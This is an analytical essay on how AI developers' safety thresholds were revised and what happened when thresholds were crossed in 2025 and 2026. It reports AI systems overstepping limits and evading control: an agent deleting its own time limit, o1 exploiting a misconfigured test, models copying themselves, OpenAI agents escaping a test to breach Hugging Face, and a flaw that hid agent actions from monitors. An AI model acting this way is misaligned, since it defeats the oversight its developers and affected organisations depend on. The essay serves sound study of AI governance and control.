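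Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions in the third version to identify the threats that warranted the strictest measures. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, to cover less severe threats. One level covers weapons attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Another applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. OpenAI had removed its lower levels a year earlier.

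Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI research is a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially beyond historical rates, so the company can confirm that a model has crossed it only after the acceleration has begun. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is met when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling of the rate of progress. Google DeepMind's higher level, full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, calls for exceptional security, but the company emphasizes that the whole industry must adopt it.

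Two clauses give Google DeepMind discretion in applying its framework. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely and may reset the alert if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant. That is sensible after a false alarm, but a company could also keep resetting the alert each time a new model reaches it. The second clause allows the company to conclude that its own release adds little risk if rivals' similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall but criticizes its reliance on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

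### Five kinds of change

The revisions fall into five kinds, and a single update can include more than one. Each pair of quotations below comes from one developer's policies or its own description of them.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The level went up | Anthropic, 2025: "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Anthropic, 2026: "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
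| The consequence changed | Anthropic, 2025: a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards | Anthropic, 2026: delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| The next level stayed undefined | Anthropic's promise, until 2025: "define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time we develop ASL-N models" | Anthropic, 2026: "we cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" |
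| The standard of proof fell | Anthropic, 2024: "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds" | Anthropic, 2026: "discuss whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" |
| The scope narrowed | OpenAI, 2023: persuasion "strong enough to convince almost anyone" is Critical | OpenAI, 2025: persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" |

Most of the examples come from Anthropic, partly because it explains its changes in more detail than the other developers do. A company that rewrote its thresholds without recording the changes would look more consistent than it was.

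The change is smaller than the quotations suggest, because in 2025 Anthropic already had a higher research threshold above the entry-level one. The 2026 policy keeps a version of the higher threshold, and a separate threshold for misaligned systems covers part of what the entry-level one covered. This separate threshold applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that might plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later. Anthropic still has to report on that risk, but the ability to do a junior researcher's work no longer puts a model over a threshold.

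The ASL-3 footnote reduced the security required for a dangerous ability without changing the definition of that ability. The clauses about rivals, which all three developers now have, also change the required safeguards rather than the definition. Each clause is reasonable on its own, because a fifth model may add little danger when four public models can already help an attacker. But every developer after the first can use this argument, and each release makes it stronger for the next. Companies could therefore all abandon a safeguard that each would have kept if the others had.

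A developer that leaves a level undefined avoids committing to an early guess, which can be wrong, as Anthropic found with self-copying models. But it then writes the definition when it already knows which models it wants to release and what the safeguards will cost. The father in the bicycle example would be doing the same if he drew no line until his daughter was nearly tall enough. Google DeepMind also says that it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a level.

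A change in the standard of proof is the easiest to overlook, because the description of the dangerous ability can stay the same. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The safeguards apply if the developer must show that the model is safely below the threshold, but not if it must determine that the model has crossed it, because the model probably has not. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it had not shown that the model needed them. It applied them because it could not rule out that the model did.

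Developers say they made this change because dangerous capabilities have become harder to rule out. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the entry-level research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Google DeepMind also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. The developers are probably right about the difficulty, because when a model scores near the top of every test, the tests can no longer show that it lacks an ability. But under the old standard, that difficulty was itself a reason to apply the safeguards. Anthropic partly followed this logic when it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to establish that the model had crossed the threshold.

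Some developers have narrowed their definitions of dangerous capability, and others have broadened them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, while Google DeepMind added manipulation and a tier for less severe harm to its own.

### Whether the changes come when a threshold is near

Developers say that early thresholds were guesses and that some safeguards did not fit the threat. A skeptic can answer that companies tend to discover such problems shortly before a threshold would impose a burden on them. This can be tested against the dates in the table, which lists the main changes that made a framework less demanding, along with the closest sign that a relevant threshold was near.

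| Change | Date | How near the threshold was |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops treating self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 | 15 October 2024 | Unclear |
| Anthropic withdraws the promise to define the next level's tests in time | 31 March 2025 | 52 days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI removes persuasion | 15 April 2025 | Its latest models were at Medium, one level below High |
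| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security | 14 May 2025 | 8 days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic drops the pause pledge | 24 February 2026 | 14 days after it reported difficulty ruling out the entry-level research threshold |
| Anthropic tightens the definition of doubled progress | 8 July 2026 | 7 days before a date by which METR thinks a crossing plausible |

Five of the six changes came when a relevant threshold was close, though the persuasion case is weak because a model can stay one level below High for years. The timing of the ASL-3 footnote is the most striking. If Anthropic had picked a day at random from the 330 between versions 2.1 and 3.0, it would have had about a 2.4% chance of picking one of the eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

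The July change is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart, so any date in that period falls within about three weeks of a new version. Anthropic was, however, close to the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August risk report imply progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, against a threshold of 2. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking it had not.

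The February rewrite fits the skeptic's claim better. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, two reports before the rewrite appeared, it said the entry-level threshold was difficult to rule out, so it very probably knew how close the threshold was while drafting version 3.0. The pause pledge also imposes no burden while models are far from triggering it, but a growing one as they approach a threshold.

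The timing of a change alone cannot show a bad motive, however, because a company about to apply a rule has to read it closely and may then find real mistakes. As with any dropped proxy, it helps more to ask whether the reason for the change holds regardless of how near the threshold was.

Anthropic's reasons mostly pass that test. If model theft by insiders adds little to the risk of misuse, that was already true in 2024, and one company could not pause for everyone then either. However, a reason available for years does not explain why the company acted on it only when it did. An independent reason shows that a change was not arbitrary, but the company might still have kept the rule if doing so had been easy. It is unclear whether Anthropic's security already met the stricter standard that the ASL-3 footnote relaxed. If it did, the company gained little from the change, and the innocent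 explanation becomes much more likely.

The dates also don't support the stronger claim that developers move a threshold whenever they get close to it. In April 2025 OpenAI's models were closer to High in biology than in persuasion, yet OpenAI kept the biology category and treated a model as High in it three months later. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it kept the wording of its lower weapons threshold almost unchanged and narrowed only the security that the threshold required. In August 2026 OpenAI added precautions because it was getting closer to a Critical model.

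Anthropic tightened the threshold in July, but on 10 November 2026 it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the new version, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. If Anthropic had written the July definition to avoid admitting that it had crossed the threshold, it delayed the admission by four months at most. The July definition excluded cases in which AI help merely makes up for a slowdown, but METR had not found such a case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

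## The argument that every threshold can be crossed without alarm

A developer that has rewritten one threshold can rewrite the next, and so can anyone else who judges AI. If people did this every time a system reached the standard, no ability would ever count as the alarming one. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. People will decide to change course only when they judge that the target predicate applies, for example that AI has become dangerous.
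2. They judge this by proxies, such as whether a system can break out of the computer it runs on.
3. When a system meets a proxy, they revise the proxy instead of applying the predicate.
4. Nothing limits how often they can do this.

Therefore AI systems can cross every concrete threshold without alarm.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a critic must reject at least one of them. Most of the support comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about the arrival of AGI and Scott Alexander's essay about danger.

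### Yudkowsky and the smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that nobody should wait for a "fire alarm" before preparing for AGI, because there would never be one. He began with *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968) had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had been equally likely to report it, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of eight. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of the students reported it.

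Eight groups is a small sample, but *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* cites Fischer and colleagues' review of 105 studies as confirmation that people help less when others are present. The review also found that the difference shrinks when the emergency is unmistakable.

Yudkowsky attributes the students' silence to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. Latane and Darley put more weight on interpretation, arguing that people who see others stay calm may conclude there is no danger. The students' later accounts fit this second explanation better. Those who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, and suggested steam, air-conditioning vapor or artificial smog. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They had found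 a harmless reading of the evidence, much as people do when they revise a proxy, and didn't feel they were ignoring a fire.

The participants were also right that there was no fire. Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, points out in a reply to Yudkowsky that these experiments never involve real danger. They show that groups react less than individuals, but it is harder to say which reaction is wrong.

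Yudkowsky argues that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. An alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected the signs of AGI to remain as open to argument as the smoke. He also claims that a technology two years away feels much the same to the people working on it as one fifty years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, and he grants that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

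He also described a conference panel where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they gave two answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on the pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. The puzzle forecast seems to have held, but narrowly, since the 90% result came in 2019. The panelists were confident about AGI in general but not about particular proxies for it. Experts who don't name a proxy in advance can decide what each result means after they see it.

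Yudkowsky thinks people who dismiss early milestones are partly right, because the first impressive tasks that machines accomplish will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Suppose researchers list 20 tasks that seem to require general intelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of having a shortcut nobody suspects. Each task is probably a sound test, but the chance that at least one has a shortcut is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a narrow program will probably pass that one first. Yudkowsky himself discounted Deep Blue. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, because its designers had used fairly general methods.

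The problem is that people who have correctly dismissed ten milestones will expect to dismiss the eleventh. Yudkowsky thought leading researchers already had a standard that would move further away as AI improved. From their articles, he inferred that they would believe AGI was close when an AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical, and that whatever they learned to build stopped feeling magical to them.

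### Alexander on danger

Yudkowsky wrote about when AGI would arrive, and Scott Alexander makes the corresponding argument about danger in his 2024 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, do things its creators had neither programmed nor wanted, and edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these, and each case had turned out to be dull.

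An "AI scientist" from the Japanese company Sakana ran into a time limit and removed the limit from its code. The programmer Jimmy Koppel explained that its coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model deleted the timer. In another case, testers asked OpenAI's o1 to break into a protected file. They had set up the test wrongly and left the file out of reach, but o1 found a badly configured part of the system and used it to start a new copy of the test environment and get the file. OpenAI called this benign but also said it showed key elements of power seeking.

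Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagines a future where everyone knows that AIs sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers, and people treat it as one more job for the cybersecurity department.

He admits that he can't call the reaction wrong, and in these two cases it was mostly right. The 2010 list left out how skilled the system was and why it acted. In OpenAI's other tests, o1 solved some high-school-level hacking challenges but no college-level ones, so its escape was stronger evidence of the testers' mistake than of its ability. That is an independent reason to revise the proxy, but anyone who revises it for that reason should also say how skilled an escaping system must be to count as dangerous. Otherwise, when a better hacker escapes, there will be no standard for judging whether it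 is dangerous.

### Steps too small to matter

People can also cross a threshold without noticing, even if they never revise its definition. In the *sorites* paradox, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, so after enough removals a single grain must still be a heap. The father who promised his daughter a bicycle when she was tall could make the same mistake. She grows less than a fifth of a millimetre a day. He never changes what he means by "tall", but no single day's growth seems enough to make her tall, so he keeps waiting to buy the bicycle.

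A fixed threshold would solve the problem of AI capabilities growing too gradually for anyone to notice, because a system would one day cross it, but it would not help if the people who set thresholds later discard them.

With AI, the small steps are new models. Suppose each one raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, and regulators object only to increases above 0.5 points. After 20 models, the chance has risen by 4 points, eight times the most they would accept from a single model. The clauses about rivals' models in the developers' safety frameworks invite the same step-by-step comparison.

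The two problems can make each other worse. When a model passes a threshold, it may be barely better than the one before, which did no visible harm. That looks like evidence that the threshold was too low, so people raise it. Each increase can be small enough to look like a technical correction, but ten increases of 5% raise a threshold by 63%. Someone who compares each model and each threshold only with the previous one will see nothing remarkable at any point. Alexander notices something similar about intelligence. A single advance tends to seem like a mere trick, but many advances together make it look as if the critics have been moving the goalposts.

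### Acting without a verdict

Premise 1, that people change course only when they judge that the predicate applies, is too strong. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing their house is on fire. In 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not concluded that the model did. People probably demand more certainty as precautions become more burdensome, so the premise is more plausible for halting a company's research than for putting filters on a chatbot.

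Grace objects more broadly that societies have often acted on a danger without any moment when everyone agreed it was real. Worry about recombinant DNA, genetic material combined from different sources, began with a few people and grew until researchers met at Asilomar to discuss precautions, though some scientists were opposed until the end. National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, came after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had been investigating before that. She thinks people normally exchange impressions of a danger, expressing a little more concern each time if the last remark was well received, until the group acts or drops the subject.

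Her histories are brief, and she calls the impression she draws from them tentative. They also count more against Yudkowsky than against premise 1. The people who banned CFCs had judged them dangerous, even if they reached that judgment gradually. The histories show that alarm can build over years and still lead to action.

A defender of Yudkowsky can accept all this and reply that gradual concern is often too slow. Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after scientists had warned about them, and many governments reacted late to Covid. If clear alarms rarely occur by themselves, that is a reason to build some. Grace agrees that people can build them, and points out that fire alarms were invented too. She thinks people obey fire alarms partly because an authority decided what the sound would mean in advance, when nobody had to admit to being afraid.

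An alarm's sound is not enough without that authority. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also rang, and people with calm companions still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited, some growing more nervous, then responded quickly when someone in a vest told them to go. These are demonstrations rather than published studies, but they suggest that a shared signal works best when someone is responsible for acting on it.

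Her reply also bears on premise 2, that people judge by proxies. They do, but their proxies include more than tests of machines. Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because someone else had taken responsibility for the judgment. A skeptic can dismiss a Go program by explaining how it works, but would have to answer a respected scientist's warning in some other way, such as by arguing that the scientist is mistaken.

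### Applying the word without alarm

Premise 3, that people revise the proxy instead of applying the predicate, does not always hold. Simon said Deep Blue thinks, Hofstadter came to attribute thought to chatbots, and in 2026 the leaders of some AI companies declared that AGI had arrived. Yudkowsky had expected that even calling AGI imminent would stay embarrassing until AGI was very near, so either he was wrong or AGI is very near. He was right that no sign would settle the matter for everyone, since people immediately disputed the declarations.

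The declarations also produced no alarm, so they did not refute the argument's conclusion. They point to another way of crossing a threshold quietly, in which people apply the word but no longer see it as a reason to act. This is consistent with Premise 1, under which the judgment is necessary for a change of course but need not be sufficient.

"AGI" is a poor word for testing this, however, because it doesn't mean "dangerous". Someone who expects AGI to be good for the world can consistently announce its arrival without alarm. Jensen Huang's definition, an agent that builds one hit app, is so modest that meeting it is no cause for fear. To show that a word has lost its force, one would need to find people who once said an ability would call for drastic action, and who now agree that a system has it but carry on as before.

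In Alexander's imagined future, people agree that the AI really tried to escape. The same description would have horrified them in 2010, but now they file a report. Grace mentions a similar real case, the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all from the restaurant. According to the evacuation expert Ed Galea, diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but felt they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports this explanation of the deaths.

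A defender of the argument can therefore rewrite premise 3: when a system meets a proxy, people either revise the proxy or apply the predicate without treating it as a reason to act. The conclusion follows again, but the argument becomes harder to test, because a critic who denies that the AI is dangerous and a company that admits it without alarm now both count as support. A crossing would still refute the claim that alarm never comes if people with the power to act then concluded publicly that they had to change course.

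### Whether harm sets a limit

Visible harm is the most likely limit on how often people can revise a proxy. It is much harder to deny that a hospital was harmed when its computers stopped working than to argue that a test score shows less than it seems to. People who disagree about whether a system could do damage will therefore mostly agree after it does some.

Whether this limit takes effect in time depends on which harms come first. The chance that a small accident happens before a catastrophe is 10/11, or 91%, if small accidents are ten times as frequent, but only 50% if the two are equally frequent. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would be worse still, because it would cause no small accidents to learn from.

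Yudkowsky doubts that people would learn much from small AI accidents. He argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number stored as plain text won't become competent when thieves publish a hundred million of those numbers. This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. After the Titanic sank, governments agreed that ships must carry lifeboats for everyone on board, and later passengers benefited. The worry about AI is that the first great disaster might leave few people to benefit from the lesson.

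Even after overwhelming and unmistakable harm, people can disagree about how to respond. Grace considers Hiroshima the natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. She adds that surrendering may not be a good equivalent of evacuating a building in response to an alarm.

### From "can" to "will"

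The argument shows at most that AI systems *can* cross every threshold without alarm. It doesn't show that they *will*, which would require people to discount every crossing. If people discount each crossing with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of ten quiet crossings is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of twenty is about 12%. With a probability of 0.99, the chance of twenty is about 82%. A strong tendency to discount crossings is therefore compatible with an alarm at some point, though an extremely strong one makes an alarm unlikely.

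Independence is again doubtful, because largely the same people judge each crossing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would discount every crossing, whatever it was, and that otherwise they discount each one with a probability of 0.8. After ten crossings without alarm, the chance that they would discount every crossing rises from 50% to about 90%. A long run without alarm is therefore some reason to expect the next crossing to pass the same way, though a single genuine alarm would reduce that 90% to zero.

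### Too many alarms

Treating every milestone as alarming may not make people react enough, because they stop paying attention to frequent alarms. Grace collected posts about people ignoring fire alarms, including one from a resident who expects to sit through a real fire some day because the building's alarm goes off so often. Grace herself fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she was fairly unconcerned by the last time. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with colored dots, participants who learned that more of their mistakes were false alarms became stricter.

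A warning can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one milestone in 50 is dangerous. If a commentator warns about every milestone, the chance that any given one is dangerous is still 2% after the warning. If another commentator warns about every dangerous milestone and one in ten of the harmless ones, a warning raises the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. The second commentator's warnings are still wrong five times out of six, but a 17% chance of serious danger is a good reason to investigate.

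The embarrassment that Yudkowsky wants people to overcome may therefore be useful in moderation. Grace suggests that it could restrain people who would otherwise take burdensome precautions too readily. In one of the two cases in Alexander's essay, the headline "An AI rewrote its own code to remove a restriction" was literally true of Sakana's program, but Koppel's explanation made it look silly. Anyone who had announced a machine rebellion over that deleted timer would have found it harder to be taken seriously about the other case, o1, which had actually broken into something.

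## What followed when thresholds were crossed in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least five times that a model had reached one of their written thresholds, or that they could not rule it out. In the same period, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, and the leaders of two companies declared that AGI had arrived. If people always explained a crossing away, no one with the power to act would have called for a change of course in response.

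### Safeguards applied as planned

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began preparing these safeguards when its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but Anthropic expected later models to come closer to the threshold. According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), the safeguards included a limit on the data leaving the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a complete model. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 standard.

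OpenAI took similar steps. In June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the High level in biology, and it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High. For cybersecurity, OpenAI first said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, then in February 2026 treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High.

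In all three cases the company applied the safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed them. This was sensible, but the company still released the model, so its plans hardly changed.

### A red line that nobody had agreed on

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely available language models had crossed that line by copying themselves. The researchers let each model run commands on a computer and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". They counted a trial as a success if the running AI system created a separate, working copy of itself without human help. Neither model refused in any trial, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five.

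Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but even one success shows that a model can do the task. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, more capable models could not replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues argued that if weaker models could, the risk was severe and society should act immediately.

Many readers disputed what the result meant. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread named after the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, comments called the claim "clearly false" and the paper a "nothing-burger". Commenters pointed out that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and that the models had only copied files and started a program on a machine they already controlled. One wrote that an AI could spread only by earning money for computing power or breaking into other servers.

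These objections are mostly fair reasons to revise the proxy. The point about viruses was just as true before the experiment, and Anthropic had stopped treating self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards two months before the paper appeared. The commenter who mentioned money and other servers also described what a more worrying system could do. But another reader, who was not a technical expert, thought the result seemed bad and wanted others to confirm it, much as the students in the smoke-filled room had looked to the people around them. The reader also wondered whether waiting for "The Adult In The Room" to say everything is fine "is the thing that kills us".

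Press coverage peaked seven weeks after the paper's release. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) reported that the paper had "sparked alarm within the global tech community", and AIwire's *AI Scientists From China Warn AI Has Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2025) followed a day later. The researchers' website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, collects worried remarks from academics and the head of a French AI safety center, none of whom ran an AI company or a regulator. No developer or government is known to have changed course because of the paper. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), repeated the claim in March.

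Later tests came closer to what the critics had asked for. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures skills that a model would need in order to spread across the internet, such as buying computing power and passing the identity checks required to open a financial account. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considers models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

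UK AISI says that a model that fails these tests probably cannot replicate on its own, but that passing all of them would not prove that it can. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) found only two studies of replication good enough to review, and their findings conflicted. The paper rated the evidence "speculative", a term it uses for the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger.

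They also write in their review that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Anyone who insists on realistic evidence may therefore have to wait for an accident to provide it.

### The summer of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that intruders had entered its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the intruders were very probably its own AI agents, which had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion.

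OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let each piece of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety as well.

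At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In August it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The intrusion also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework, which required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating, but its agents did real damage during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards the company already used for released products would probably have prevented the intrusion.

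Meanwhile, OpenAI was evaluating GPT-6 Astra, which had not taken part. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, after the model found unknown flaws in well-protected software and turned them into working attacks. It released Astra two days later.

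When OpenAI released Astra, it at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that can interrupt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these monitors may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI's willingness to risk disrupting its customers' work suggests that it takes its own finding at least somewhat seriously.

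OpenAI cited both the intrusion and the threshold when it explained the slowdown, so their effects are hard to separate. But it attributed the two-week pause, which also applied to models other than Astra, to the intrusion. The threshold finding led to separate measures, including monitoring whenever Astra used tools, the pause in less secure Astra work, and the limits on release. Both causes probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

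OpenAI defended the release with a test modeled on the intrusion. With safeguards off, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test from a known incident and had since trained Astra to respect such limits, so Astra might behave differently in a new kind of situation. According to Axios, OpenAI also acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

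### Autumn pauses and official reactions

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development. He proposed giving independent evaluators inside AI companies the same access as employees, having governments and industry jointly govern the pace of progress, and coordinating with China on safety. Altman agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

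On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US federal websites over the summer. Within hours, it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls this the company's second pause in three months.

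Press reports linked the pause to the federal websites, but OpenAI linked it to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The dates fit OpenAI's account better. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. The pause therefore began on 20 September, the day of the configuration incident and five days before the disclosure about federal websites.

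During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

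OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the press reported the cancellation.

Officials reacted less consistently than the companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so the intrusion cannot have prompted it.

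On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei welcomed it because it encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump had said days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The government asked for more oversight but rejected a slowdown, which is at most a weak form of alarm.

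### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to rate the work. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

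The trend worried people who could act on it, although no single day marked a crossing. In an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and argued that current systems already showed signs of taking part in their own development. In November he proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better.

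On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI research. Twenty days later Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic completed a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of this research about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait would do so 67% of the time. Researchers could presumably keep using the previous model, so the rule would slow them by less than these figures suggest.

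Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The research threshold was probably not the immediate reason. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a stock market filing on 26 October, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold. Amodei also denied that an incident had caused the delay.

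UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and made up for some of the lost time.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who judged it crossed | Alarm | Response within weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
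| Self-replication "red line", December 2024 | Pan and colleagues | Only among people unable to act on it | None known |
| ASL-3, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic, as a precaution | No | Planned safeguards; model released |
| High in biology, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI, as a precaution | Little | Planned safeguards; model released |
| High in cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI, as a precaution | Little | Planned safeguards; model released |
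| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No written threshold | Yes | Two-week training pause; stricter security and monitoring |
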